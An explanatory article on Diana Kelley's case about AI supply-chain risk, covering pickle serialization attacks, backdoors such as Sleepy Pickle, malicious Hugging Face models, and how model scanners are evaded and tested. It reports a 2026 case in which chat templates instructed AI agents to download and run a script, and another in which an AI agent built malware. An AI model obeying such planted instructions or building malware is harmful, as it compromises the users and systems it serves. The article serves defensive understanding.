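# Diana Kelley on AI supply-chain risks: model files, serialization attacks and AI bills of materials

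## Who Diana Kelley is and what she argues

Diana Kelley is an American cybersecurity executive who writes and speaks about the security of artificial intelligence. Since 2023 she has argued that organisations use outside AI models without checking them, that a downloaded model can carry malicious code, and that few security teams know which models their colleagues have installed. She wants organisations to scan models before use, list each AI system's components, and find out where those components came from. She made most of these arguments as chief information security officer (CISO), the head of digital security, at Protect AI, a Seattle company that sold security software for AI. She is now CISO at Noma Security, another AI security company.

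### Career and public statements

Kelley came to security through her own mistake. In CyberArk's *Securing Data Amid the AI Gold Rush* (2023), a podcast interview, she recalled running the networks of a Massachusetts startup in the 1990s. Somebody broke into a server she had set up to distribute the company's software patches. She noticed and fixed the problem quickly, and decided that building systems was not enough if she could not also protect them.

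SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, lists her later posts, including general manager at Symantec, global executive security advisor at IBM Security and cybersecurity chief technology officer at Microsoft. Her interest in AI dates from IBM. The company had built Watson, a system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and the security team set out to train it as an analyst for a security operations centre, where staff watch for attacks. They called the result Watson for Cyber. In Curiouser & Curiouser's *Your LLM Has No Idea What It's Doing*, a podcast interview from her time at Noma, Kelley described how hard it was to teach Watson context. The phrase "salting the hash", for example, can refer to seasoning breakfast, but in cryptography it means adding random data to a password before scrambling it. She had told CyberArk that working in a narrow field still helped, because the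 team could check the system's accuracy within it.

Protect AI (2023) announced Kelley's appointment on 8 June 2023. Palo Alto Networks' *Extends AI security leadership with comprehensive protection for the entire AI lifecycle* (2025) reported on 22 July 2025 that the company had completed its purchase of Protect AI. Newsworthy's *Noma Security Strengthens Leadership Team with Key Appointments* (2025) reported on 4 August that she had moved to Noma. Kelley told Curiouser & Curiouser that she chose another startup because she expects startups to solve many of the security problems around AI.

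Six public statements from the Protect AI years contain most of her case:

- June 2023: the CyberArk interview, in her third week at the company.
- January 2024: Kelley's *A CISO’s perspective on how to understand and address AI risk*, a column for the trade publication SC Media.
- August 2024: Kelley's *Why LLMs Are Just the Tip of the AI Security Iceberg*, written for the security news site Dark Reading. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.) This is the fullest version of the argument about outside components.
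- January 2025: Kelley's *MLSecOps*, a second SC Media column.
- March 2025: Help Net Security's *A CISO’s guide to securing AI models*.
- May 2025: an episode of Cloud Security Podcast by Google (2025). Metacast's *Protecting the Learning Machines* (2025) names her as the guest and lists the questions, one of which concerns the role of third-party assessments in establishing where data came from.

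Both of her recent employers sold products for the problems she describes. In the press release announcing her appointment, Protect AI said it was "defining and leading a new market segment within security called MLSecOps", which is also the name of the practice she recommends. Palo Alto Networks lists model scanning among the capabilities of the combined company. Noma sells AI discovery software, which finds the AI systems a customer is running, according to CIO Influence's *Interview with Diana Kelley, Chief Information Security Officer (CISO) at Noma Security*. Her views were sometimes hard to separate from Protect AI's. The company's *Posts by Diana Kelley* lists eight articles on its own blog between January 2024 and June 2025, and The MLSecOps Podcast's *AI Beyond the Hype* calls her a longtime host of that show. However, her four articles above name no Protect AI product, and her interest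 in the subject predates the job, as she had already taught an online class on how AI systems fail, by attack or by poor design. Still, her claims that a danger is common or that few companies guard against it need support from people who have no product to sell.

### Pre-trained models, model hubs and supply-chain attacks

A machine-learning model is mostly a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts them until the model turns inputs, such as a photograph or a sentence, into useful outputs, such as a label or a reply. Training a capable model from scratch takes a lot of data, computing power and skill, so most organisations download a pre-trained model, which somebody else has trained, and use or adapt it. They find it on a model hub, a public site where anyone can upload and download models. Hugging Face is the largest. By early 2024 it held more than 540,000 models, up from fewer than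 100,000 at the end of 2022, according to the Dark Reading news story excerpted in Protect AI's *To Spot Attacks Through AI Models, Companies Need Visibility*.

Suppose an insurer wants software that sorts incoming claims by urgency. One of its engineers downloads a suitable language model from a hub, trains it further on several thousand old claims, and connects it to the live claims database. The job may take an afternoon and cost nothing in licence fees. The insurer now depends on a stranger's file that is connected to its customers' medical and financial records.

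A supply-chain attack exploits this kind of dependence. The attacker tampers with something the insurer will bring in itself, rather than breaking in. Software companies have known about the problem for years, because nearly all programs include code libraries that other people wrote. The AI supply chain adds models and datasets to those libraries and tools. Kelley told CyberArk that people adopt pre-trained models for the head start, but that some of the models contain "Trojan horses", which can let an attacker see the data the new owner feeds in.

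### The argument in four premises

Kelley's articles and interviews together make a case with four premises and a practical conclusion, though she has never laid it out as a formal argument.

1. Organisations build their AI systems on models and tools from outside. In her August 2024 article Kelley describes a "vast ecosystem" of tools, open-source components and data sources around each model. Her January 2024 column has a number: the software company Synopsys found open-source components in the supply chains of more than 80% of analytics, big-data and AI workloads. Kelley adds that many of these components are models from sites like Hugging Face, but she gives no count. The Synopsys figure therefore supports a general dependence on open-source software better than it supports a dependence on downloaded models. The growth of Hugging Face makes the narrower claim plausible, though the number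 of uploads does not show how many companies put one to work.

2. A model file can carry hostile code. Her name for the technique is a model serialization attack, in which someone hides code in the saved file. Kelley also holds that this is already going on. Protect AI's *Our CISO, Diana Kelley, was interviewed for Silicon Republic* quotes her as saying that attackers "are already hiding malicious operators in models". Whether an attack can work and whether criminals use it are separate matters. A laboratory demonstration is enough for the possibility, while the claim about attackers needs actual files from hubs or from companies that suffered a breach.

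3. Models run with wide access to an organisation's systems, because they have to draw on its data. This premise sets the size of the damage. Hostile code in a model on an isolated test machine can do little; the same code beside the claims database can do a lot.

4. Most organisations cannot see what they have taken in. Kelley writes that most businesses and government agencies lack both a view of where the threats are and the tools to enforce rules on what enters their systems. Her best-known comparison comes from the January 2024 column: anyone would expect a company to scan a PDF that arrives by email, yet few companies scan the models they download. Kelley cites no survey for that. The column does cite the law firm Baker McKenzie, which found that 76% of companies deploying AI had policies to manage its risks and that only 24% of executives thought the policies even "somewhat effective".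 That is a measure of confidence in policies, and a company could have poor policies and still know exactly which models it runs.

From these she concludes that organisations should scan outside components, list them and trace their origins. If outside components are everywhere and some are hostile, an organisation needs a model scanner to inspect files before anyone loads them. The AI bill of materials, which she proposed in August 2024, is meant to record what is installed when nobody knows. She had already called for tracing in the 2023 interview, where she urged companies to ask of any data or pre-trained model where the data came from, whether it is biased and whether anyone cleaned it properly. Her idea of provenance (the record of a model's or dataset's origin and changes) thus covered quality as well as sabotage from the start.

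Scans, lists of components and records of origin cannot replace one another. A scan may find a suspicious instruction in a file but will not show who trained the model or on what data. A complete list can include a hostile model under its correct name. A good record of origin gives limited assurance if an intruder had already broken into the computers of the honest company that made the model.

Some of Kelley's advice does not depend on spotting the bad file. The January 2024 column recommends giving systems only the access they need and running them in separated environments, so that an attack spreads less far. This addresses the wide access in premise 3, and it would still help the insurer if a scanner missed something. The column also describes a weakness that model scanning does not address. MLflow, a popular open-source program for managing machine-learning work, had flaws that let an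 attacker take over the whole system without planting anything in a model. The fix was an ordinary software update, which Kelley also recommends.

"How a model file can carry an attack" gives the evidence on premises 2 and 3. "Scanning models before use" covers the scanning remedy and what scans of public hubs have found. "Listing the parts of an AI system and tracing their origin" covers premise 4 and the other two remedies. "What the evidence supports in Kelley's case" assesses the whole argument, including how much companies depend on downloaded models.

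### MLSecOps

Kelley places all of this inside a wider practice called MLSecOps (machine learning security operations), which she explains by analogy with software development. Software companies once kept the people who wrote programs apart from the people who ran them. DevOps joined development and operations and automated the path between them, so that changes could go out continually. Security checks had often been left to the end, and DevSecOps added them to every step. Machine-learning teams have their own version of DevOps, called MLOps, for deploying and maintaining models. In the January 2025 column, Kelley defines MLSecOps as MLOps with security in every phase, "from data collection and model training to deployment and monitoring".

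Kelley argues that teams cannot simply apply DevSecOps to models, because models change in ways that ordinary programs do not. Teams retrain them on new data, and an attacker who can alter the data can corrupt the model without changing any code. An attacker may also be able to copy a valuable model by reverse-engineering it. These differences are real, but they have little to do with hostile code in a downloaded file, which is close to a conventional software attack delivered in a new type of file. Kelley told CyberArk that the field has "a leg up" because it already knows what a secure development process looks like. On that reading, MLSecOps extends existing practice to files and tools it had not covered. One of her examples was the Jupyter notebook, a document in which machine-learning engineers keep code, data, results and sometimes a password. She said that nobody was scanning these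 notebooks in 2023.

In her January 2025 column, Kelley lists model scanning alongside securing the pipeline and watching for odd behaviour, and presents third-party assessment as the way to protect the supply chain. She does not say at what point in the process either should happen. She is more specific about assessment in the 2023 interview, where she says a company choosing an AI vendor can ask for a SOC 2 report (an outside audit of how a service provider protects data) and then ask what the vendor does to secure its own machine-learning work. This is sensible advice for buying from a vendor, but it is harder to apply to the insurer, whose engineer bought nothing and signed no contract. An anonymous uploader on a model hub has no audit report to send, and whoever reviews suppliers may never see a free download. Kelley does recognise part of this problem. She writes that security staff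 and machine-learning teams often work in silos, and she advises CISOs to start by auditing the AI their organisation already has.

The Help Net Security article divides the later part of a model's life into four phases. At release, the team tests the model, documents it and its dependencies, checks for unvetted open-source libraries and adds a digital signature so that later changes can be detected. At deployment, automatic rules can take a model out of service if it tries to access data it should not have. During operation, the team limits who may use the model and watches for unusual requests. During monitoring, the team looks for declining accuracy and for inputs designed to fool the model.

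All four phases start from a model that is nearly ready for production. The insurer's engineer opened the downloaded file much earlier, on the first afternoon, to train the model further. Hostile code that runs when a program loads the file would have run then, perhaps weeks before any release check. For a pre-trained model, scanning "before use" has to mean scanning before anyone first opens the file.

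## How a model file can carry an attack

In her January 2025 column, Kelley defined a model serialization attack as one in which somebody injects malicious code while saving a model to a file, "effectively turning the model into a modern day Trojan Horse" that can compromise systems on deployment. She had already warned CyberArk about "Trojan horses" in 2023, adding that an attacker might also see other activity on the systems where a company trains the model. In a 2024 Dark Reading story that Protect AI excerpted, she said models "tend to run with very high privilege within an organization".

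The definition is right about the mechanism but too narrow about timing. An attacker can also add code to a model file after an honest developer has saved it, as the security firm Trail of Bits explains in *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*.

### Why loading a pickle file can run code

In a computer's memory, a trained model is a collection of Python objects that hold its numbers and the structure connecting them. Serialization turns those objects into a file, and deserialization rebuilds them. Python's built-in format for this is pickle, and PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, relies on it. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports that a PyTorch file is typically a ZIP archive with a pickle file inside, so an engineer can load a pickle without knowing it.

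A pickle file is a small program made up of instructions for rebuilding saved objects. Python has an interpreter that carries out these instructions in order and keeps its working material on a stack, a pile where items are added and removed at the top. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in detail. Most of the instructions do routine work, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list, but a few can fetch almost any Python function by name and call it.

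A harmless file that prints "hello" when somebody loads it would work like this:

1. An instruction gives the name of Python's ordinary print function. The interpreter looks the function up and puts it on the stack.
2. Further instructions put the text "hello" on the stack, packed as input for a function.
3. A call instruction takes both items off the stack and runs the function on the text. The word appears on the screen.
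4. A stop instruction ends the program, and the interpreter returns whatever is on top of the stack.

The user only asked to load a file. An attacker would replace the print function with one that runs operating-system commands and keep the instructions for a genuine model in the same file, so that the model still loads and works.

The pickle format allows function calls because some objects need more than a list of values. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a model whose weights (its trained numbers) are in a separate file. The pickle names a function that reads weights and the file to read, and the interpreter calls that function when it loads the pickle. The interpreter cannot distinguish this call from a hostile one. Programmers have published warnings about this risk since 2011.

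PyTorch has since made the attack harder. From version 2.6, it blocks calls to any function outside a short approved list by default. But Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular repositories offering only pickle files had at least one model that the restricted loader rejects. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their models will load, including flair, a text-processing library with a model downloaded more than a million times.

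### Keras and TensorFlow files

The Dark Reading story also said that HDF5, a format the Keras library often uses, can contain executable code, though it gives attackers a smaller opening. A Keras model is a series of layers, and an HDF5 file can hold both the layers' numbers and a description of how they fit together. Most layers are standard types built into the library. The exception is the Lambda layer, for which a developer writes a Python function. The file stores that function in compiled form, and an attacker can put code there.

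Whether the code runs also depends on the software that opens the file. JFrog, which sells software supply-chain security, notes in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* that Hugging Face's Transformers library accepts only the weights from such models and ignores the layers. The attack fails in Transformers but works if the engineer opens the same file with the regular Keras tools.

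TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a network of TensorFlow operations instead of Python instructions. Some of these operations can read or write files on the machine, so a hostile model could do damage. However, they cannot directly issue system commands, and Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attack that used the format. Kelley told Silicon Republic that attackers are already hiding "malicious operators" in models. There are many known examples if she meant hidden code in general, but none if she meant "operator" in TensorFlow's sense, as one of these operations.

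### Hidden code, backdoors and poisoned data

The insurer from the previous section could end up with a bad model in different ways. Code hidden in the file runs when the engineer loads it, and might copy the passwords on the engineer's computer. A backdoor is behaviour that somebody has trained into the weights. For example, the model might sort claims correctly but mark any claim containing a certain phrase as urgent. No separate program runs, and Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* calls code-analysis tools ill-suited to finding such behaviour. Poisoned data is training material that an attacker has altered, such as a batch of old claims with false labels. The insurer's own engineer could unknowingly train a model on it, so the attacker would never need to touch the model file.

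An attacker can create a backdoor in a model with poisoned data or with hidden code. Trail of Bits demonstrated the hidden-code method with a technique it called Sleepy Pickle. Its researchers added code to a pickle file containing GPT-2-XL, an older language model. When the file was loaded, the code changed a small part of the model's weights so that it would tell people that drinking bleach cures the flu. The weights stored in the file did not change, so comparing them with the original would not have revealed the attack. The code also checked the computer's time zone before acting, which would let an attacker target victims in one region.

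Kelley's 2025 definition covers only hidden code, and in effect so does her remark about privilege. The 2023 phrase is less clear, because machine-learning researchers also use "trojan" for a backdoor in the weights. But she described an attacker looking at a company's data and systems, which requires something to run and send information out. She treated poisoned data as a separate problem. In the same interview she linked it to "inaccurate or manipulated responses", and her 2025 column discusses manipulated training data apart from serialization attacks. None of the three statements addresses a backdoor trained into a model whose file contains no hostile code.

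### The first finds on Hugging Face

In early 2024, JFrog reported around 100 models with harmful code on Hugging Face, the first widely cited count of such models. About 95% were PyTorch models and the rest Keras, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. JFrog's main example was goober2, uploaded by a new user called baller423. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's through which the attacker can send commands.

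The evidence about who was behind it is mixed. The connection led to an address on KREONET, a South Korean research network, which suggests that a researcher made the file. A similar model from an account called star23 carried a warning not to download it. But users complained about another star23 model, and JFrog thought from their complaints that they were victims. Hugging Face blocked that model. JFrog then set up a decoy machine with fake secrets and let it connect to the attacker's server. The connection lasted a day and no commands arrived.

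JFrog's statement that the 100 or so models held "real, harmful payloads" is hard to reconcile with its later statement, in the same article, that most "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers or bug hunters to get code to run. The report proves that the attack works on a public hub, but it is weaker evidence that criminals were using the attack in 2024.

### How common are malicious files?

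*Models Are Codes* is a better measurement because it reports how many models and datasets were checked, and because experienced researchers reviewed the suspicious code by hand. Zhao and colleagues analysed 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets on a private copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Their system took each pickle or Keras file apart without loading it and looked for risky functions. It then recovered the surrounding code and traced what that code did, such as whether it collected passwords and sent them to an outside server.

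They found 91 malicious models, or about one in 7,800. Of these, 76 used pickle or a close relative and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. Nine datasets also had malicious loading scripts, one of which stole passwords from the Chrome browser. Some of the code was written by researchers as harmless demonstrations, so the number of real attacks was lower. Counting risky functions would have greatly overstated the number of attacks. For example, getattr appeared 3,775 times in model files, and the team found no malicious use of it. Protect AI's January 2024 figure of 3,354 "unsafe" models should therefore not be read as a count of attacks.

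Later totals are higher, but the hub has also grown. In a May press release, JFrog (2026) reported 495 malicious models on Hugging Face. The hub had 3.27 million public model repositories by November, which would make the rate roughly one in 6,600. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the two numbers come from different months, but it is close to the 2024 rate.

Pickle is becoming less common in new models. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025, counting those with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers only popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and reports pickle in 9.3% of 10,023. The second figure leaves out older models that people still download, so it shows what developers now publish rather than what companies have installed. The models that still use pickle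 include some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular has 7.2 million downloads a month.

Hugging Face's scanner had marked 21 pickle files in those newer repositories "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues classed all 21 as benign. An engineer who sticks to popular models is therefore unlikely to meet a malicious pickle file. The risk is greater with obscure models and those with names that imitate well-known ones.

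### The attacks of 2026

The most prominent case of 2026 used an imitation repository, not a serialized model file. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that copied the page of an OpenAI release, Privacy Filter, almost word for word. The main change was in the instructions, which told users to run start.bat on Windows or a Python script, loader.py, on other systems. The script printed fake training output while it fetched a hidden command from a public website. On Windows, that command led to a program that stole browser passwords, cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

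The payload came through a script alongside the model, and victims had to run that script themselves. The attack therefore does not fit Kelley's definition of a model serialization attack, and a tool that inspects only model files would have missed it. The case does support her broader warning about unchecked downloads. It is also better evidence of criminal intent than goober2, because demonstrating a weakness does not require a working password stealer.

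The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer considers the numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". All but ten of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. Nobody knows how many people ran the script.

Two discoveries in 2026 also had little to do with pickle. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a JFrog report on a fake Llama model discovered in November. The model's configuration file pointed to malicious Python files, which ran if the user loaded the model with a setting that permits a repository's own code. The AI agent that built the model had tested it on its own machine and published its own passwords. JFrog found no real victims, and Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. Leaving that setting off is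 sensible but not always enough. In July, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in diffusers, another Hugging Face library, that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

The other discovery involved GGUF, a popular format for running language models on one's own computer, which Zhao and colleagues had rated as secure in 2024. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) found five malicious models from two uploaders. One uploader had appended a Windows remote-control program to two model files, beyond the point where loading software stops reading. Both files also had an altered chat template, the short script that arranges a conversation into the text the model receives. The altered template included an instruction to begin every answer with a command,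 and a user who copied and ran that command would start the hidden program. The other uploader's templates responded to a trigger phrase by inserting an instruction for AI agents to download and run a script.

Unlike a malicious pickle file, these files do not run the hostile program just by being loaded. A person or an agent has to act on the text. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, so the five malicious ones were only about one in 45,000. The 2,428 in the headlines are downloads, and the number of people who ran anything is unknown. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (KIberblick, 2026) found one of the files still available on Ollama, another service for sharing models.

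### What the code can reach

Hostile code in a model file runs on whatever machine loads the file, with the permissions of the account that loaded it. Kelley's statement that models run with "very high privilege" therefore describes how companies set up their systems, and she gave no figure for how many do it that way. Her reason, that models need input from data sources, is only partly right, because a model can use the data without having the password to its source. The insurer could have one program fetch each claim and pass the text to a model that runs separately, with no access to the database or the internet.

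Trail of Bits is more cautious than Kelley about what an attacker gains. The attacker does not know where the file will end up, and isolation, limited permissions and firewalls can keep the code from doing serious harm. The malware in the fake OpenAI release, for example, first checked whether it had administrator rights and, if not, triggered the Windows prompt that asks the user to grant them.

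Still, ordinary accounts can be valuable. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* describes how an attacker might take logins for the company's source code and cloud services from a data scientist's machine and use them to steal data or tamper with other models. The insurer's engineer probably had such logins on the laptop that first opened the downloaded file. Kelley's conclusion holds for that laptop, but her reason doesn't, because the access belongs to the engineer and doesn't depend on what the model needs.

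Tight permissions also don't stop a compromised model from leaking data in its answers. In another Sleepy Pickle demonstration, the hidden code altered the model to record what users typed and repeat it all to anyone who entered a secret word. A firewall doesn't prevent this, because it has to let the model's normal answers through.

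## Scanning models before use

In her August 2024 article, Kelley tells organisations to "embrace" free, open-source security tools made for AI, including scanners that look for weaknesses in models, but she names no product. She also suggests scanning an AI bill of materials to find weak points in tools, models and code libraries. That scan could find an outdated copy of MLflow, for instance, but finding hostile code in a newly uploaded model requires a model scanner.

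Protect AI released a free model scanner, ModelScan, in 2023. The company's *Announcing ModelScan* says that nobody scans models as rigorously as they scan a PDF in an inbox, a comparison Kelley also made in her January 2024 column. The claims about what ModelScan can do come from the company, not from Kelley.

### How ModelScan works

ModelScan reads a model file without loading it, so the instructions inside never run. It picks out the functions that loading would call and compares them with a denylist, a list of known dangerous functions. It reports any matching function with a severity, such as "Critical", and passes anything not on the list.

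The announcement lists three formats: pickle, HDF5 and TensorFlow's SavedModel. Together they cover models from PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras, scikit-learn and XGBoost. Protect AI says its inspiration was PickleScan, an earlier free tool that Hugging Face uses to check uploads.

The company recommends scanning a model before anyone loads it, after any further training, and before deployment. This is more specific than Kelley's advice, and the insurer's engineer needed the first of these scans.

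In *ModelScan*, a demonstration SANS published in February 2025, McRee (2025) scanned a PyTorch model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The scanning tool, also called ModelScan, reported "No issues found". McRee then added a command to the model that reads the user's Google Cloud credentials. The altered model ran the command but still made the expected prediction, so a user would have noticed nothing wrong. A second scan flagged the function that runs system commands as Critical.

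The tool did what Protect AI says it does, but the test was easy. McRee adapted it from an example that comes with ModelScan, and a function that runs system commands is among the first anyone would put on a denylist.

### Protect AI's count of unsafe models

In January 2024, Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value* reported on a scan of more than 400,000 models on Hugging Face. ModelScan flagged 3,354 of them, including 1,347 that Hugging Face's own scanner had missed. Protect AI attributed most of the gap to the limits of Hugging Face's scanner, which checked only pickle files.

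"Unsafe" here meant that a model used functions that can run arbitrary code, whether or not anyone had put hostile code in the file. The free tool ModelScan, for example, gives the same warning for every Keras Lambda layer, whatever the layer does. Protect AI's paid scanner could read the code inside, and in one model it found instructions to download a program and run it. About 0.8% of the scanned models were unsafe in this sense, roughly 65 times the share that Zhao and colleagues judged malicious later that year.

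Protect AI also used the count to promote Guardian, a product that builds on ModelScan and checks models before they reach a company's network. Axios' *New tool will scan AI models for malware* (2024) reported its launch on 24 January, and Protect AI's article about the count ends by recommending the product. Kelley's remark about "very high privilege" appeared beside the figures in the Dark Reading story that Protect AI excerpted, but the story credited the figures to the company.

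Guardian has scanned models on Hugging Face since October 2024. By 1 April 2025, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), it had checked 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. The company says it flags code execution "regardless of intent", because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. This rule is reasonable for a bank that would rather block too much than too little, but it makes the total a very poor measure of the number of attacks.

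Other evidence suggests that most scanner warnings are false alarms. JFrog (2025) complained of a "staggering rate of false positives", and the company claimed in DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face* that its own scanner removes more than 96% of them. JFrog was promoting a rival product, but researchers have reached similar figures. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) reported in *SafePickle* that about 98% of "unsafe" labels on Hugging Face were wrong. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran four scanners, including ModelScan, on 10,000 models. Together the scanners flagged 565 models, of which eight, or about one in 70, were malicious.

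### What a denylist misses

The main objection to ModelScan is that it misses harmful files, though false alarms also waste time. A pickle file can call far more functions than anyone could review, new software releases keep adding more, and even a legitimate function can do harm if an attacker chooses its input.

The best-known evasion technique is nullifAI, which the security firm ReversingLabs named after finding it in two Hugging Face models. Both models opened a reverse shell when loaded, and PickleScan flagged neither as unsafe. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* estimated from screenshots that they had gone unnoticed for more than eight months. Hugging Face removed them soon after ReversingLabs reported them in January 2025, and improved PickleScan. Karlo Zanki, the engineer who analysed them, thought they looked more like a proof of concept than an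 active attack.

CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable 'pickles'* quotes Zanki as saying that lists of dangerous functions are "not scalable or adaptable" as threats change. That may be true, but nullifAI is poor evidence for it. By Zanki's own account, PickleScan failed because it did not process the files the way Python does, and a longer list would not have fixed that.

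Checkmarx, which also sells security software, has better evidence in *Free Hugs*. Its researchers got a hostile model past PickleScan by using a function that was not on the scanner's list of dangerous functions. ModelScan had the same gap, and the developers of both tools added the function after the researchers reported it. The researchers then found two more bypasses, one using Python's own functions and one using a common machine-learning library. They concluded that scanners of this kind "simply cannot be trusted" to detect malicious models.

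### How accurate are the scanners?

Researchers usually summarise a scanner's accuracy with a score called F1, which falls if the scanner misses malicious files and also if it raises false alarms. Kellas and colleagues gave ModelScan 84 malicious files and 252 harmless ones. It flagged 91 files, of which 75 were malicious and 16 harmless. The calculation goes like this:

- Precision is the share of flagged files that were malicious: 75 ÷ 91 = 82.4%.
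- Recall is the share of malicious files that the scanner flagged: 75 ÷ 84 = 89.3%.
- F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 85.7%.

A scanner that flagged all 336 files would have perfect recall, but its precision would be only 25% and its F1 40%.

Four teams have tested ModelScan, with very different results:

| Test | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged | F1 |
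|---|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues | 89.3% | 6.3% | 85.7% |
| Qin and colleagues | 91.6% | 4.9% | 77.6% |
| Ohayon and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 18.7% |
| Ali and Case, on 41 models found in 2026 | 29% | not measured | not measured |

Qin and colleagues' figures cover only the files that ModelScan managed to scan. It failed to scan about a fifth of their 1,051 files, and a user would have to decide what to do with those.

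The score of 18.7% deserves little weight. Ohayon and colleagues found that ModelScan flagged every harmless file, both in their own collection of 727 files and in the one that Kellas and colleagues had assembled. But when Ali and Case ran ModelScan on the Kellas collection, they got the same 16 false alarms as Kellas and colleagues. The Ohayon test probably used a different version, set-up or scoring method.

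Ohayon and colleagues built their own detector, and their main claim is that it achieved an F1 of 90.01% on their collection, against 7.23% to 62.75% for existing scanners. The comparison is less impressive than it looks, partly because the 7.23% belongs to ClamAV, a general antivirus program that does not target pickle attacks. The 90.01% also appears to be an average of two F1 scores, one for spotting malicious files and one for spotting harmless ones, whereas the scores for ClamAV and PickleScan cover malicious files only. For malicious files only, the published detection rates give the new detector an F1 of about 82%, which still beats the best existing scanner in the test. However, when the team trained the detector on their own files and tested it on the Kellas collection, it scored 81.22%, below PickleScan's 86.79%.

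The 29% is more worrying, because it comes from recent uploads rather than a test collection. Ali and Case scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones. ModelScan caught 12 of them and PickleScan 23. One of the 41 opened a reverse shell. Hugging Face's scanners and users had both missed it, and people had downloaded it 108 times in three days. The sample favours the researchers' own tool, ModelShield, because ModelShield had found all 41 models. On the 10,000 models where they also checked the other scanners' warnings by hand, ModelShield caught five of the eight malicious files.

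These 41 models are about one in 2,600 uploads, a higher rate than in the earlier counts. Ali and Case describe only two of them as real-world malware.

### Safer ways to load a model

ModelScan is still worth running because it is free, usually takes a few seconds, and can stop an attacker who reuses a familiar method. Protect AI did not present it as enough on its own either. In its announcement, the company also advised users to get models from trusted sources and to check that the file they received is the one the source published. It remains an open question what should protect users when the scanner misses something.

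An alternative to a denylist is an allowlist, which names the functions a file may call and blocks the rest. An attacker then gains nothing by finding a dangerous function missing from the denylist. PyTorch's restricted loader uses an allowlist. In the test by Kellas and colleagues, it stopped all 84 malicious files but also refused 95 of the 252 harmless ones. A user who needs one of those refused models has to approve extra functions or turn the protection off, and few users can judge which functions are safe.

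PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, tries to solve this by making a separate allowlist for each library. It works in two stages:

1. Before anyone loads a model, PickleBall analyses the source code of the library that produced it. It works out which types of object such a model can contain and which functions Python needs to rebuild them. This took a median of 14 seconds per library.
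2. When the user loads the model, PickleBall permits only those functions. If the model tries to use anything else, loading stops or the model fails later, when it needs the missing part.

PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files and loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones, compared with 157 for PyTorch's loader. It loaded all 76 models from one popular text-processing library, but only 15 of 51 from YOLOv11, a widely used image-recognition library. PickleBall also relies on the library's source code, so an attacker who tampered with the library could get a dangerous function onto the allowlist. An attacker might also combine permitted functions to do harm, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no case.

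Other researchers try to judge what a file does with a function instead of looking only at the function's name. Ohayon and colleagues trained their detector on how often each type of pickle instruction appears in a file. DITTO, by Qin and colleagues, works out what the file would do without running the risky steps, cuts the record of those actions down to the relevant parts, and asks a language model whether they look like normal loading. In their tests it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. The results depended heavily on the language model. DITTO made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but missed 24 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano, mostly obvious demonstrations that did no damage. An attacker could also write text into the file to mislead the language model. The one attempt the team describes failed, but they accept that a more sophisticated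 attack might work.

A tool can also clean every file without first trying to detect which ones are malicious. In *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense*, Gilkarov and Dubin (2025) propose a loader that refuses forbidden calls, keeps the harmless parts of the model and saves them to a new file, which is the only one the user opens. Gilkarov and Dubin report that this removed the hostile code from every malicious model they tried.

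A more direct test is to run the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can do little damage, and watch what happens. ModelShield does this and records each request the model makes to the operating system, such as opening a password file and then connecting to an outside address. It raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless files in the Kellas collection, but it missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones. In 23 of those, the code ran but only did something harmless, such as printing a message, so the misses hardly matter. Others needed Windows or software that the sandbox lacked, and a real attack could do the same, or wait for a particular date or input. Ali and Case therefore recommend using a sandbox together with scanners that read the file.

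### Changing the file format

All of these methods try to make a dangerous format safer. Hugging Face released an alternative, Safetensors, in September 2022. A Safetensors file holds a model's weights and no instructions for Python to carry out, so loading it cannot run hidden code as loading a pickle can. Outside security firms have audited the format. Its drawback is that the file does not contain the code that defines the model's structure, so the user has to get that elsewhere, usually from a standard library.

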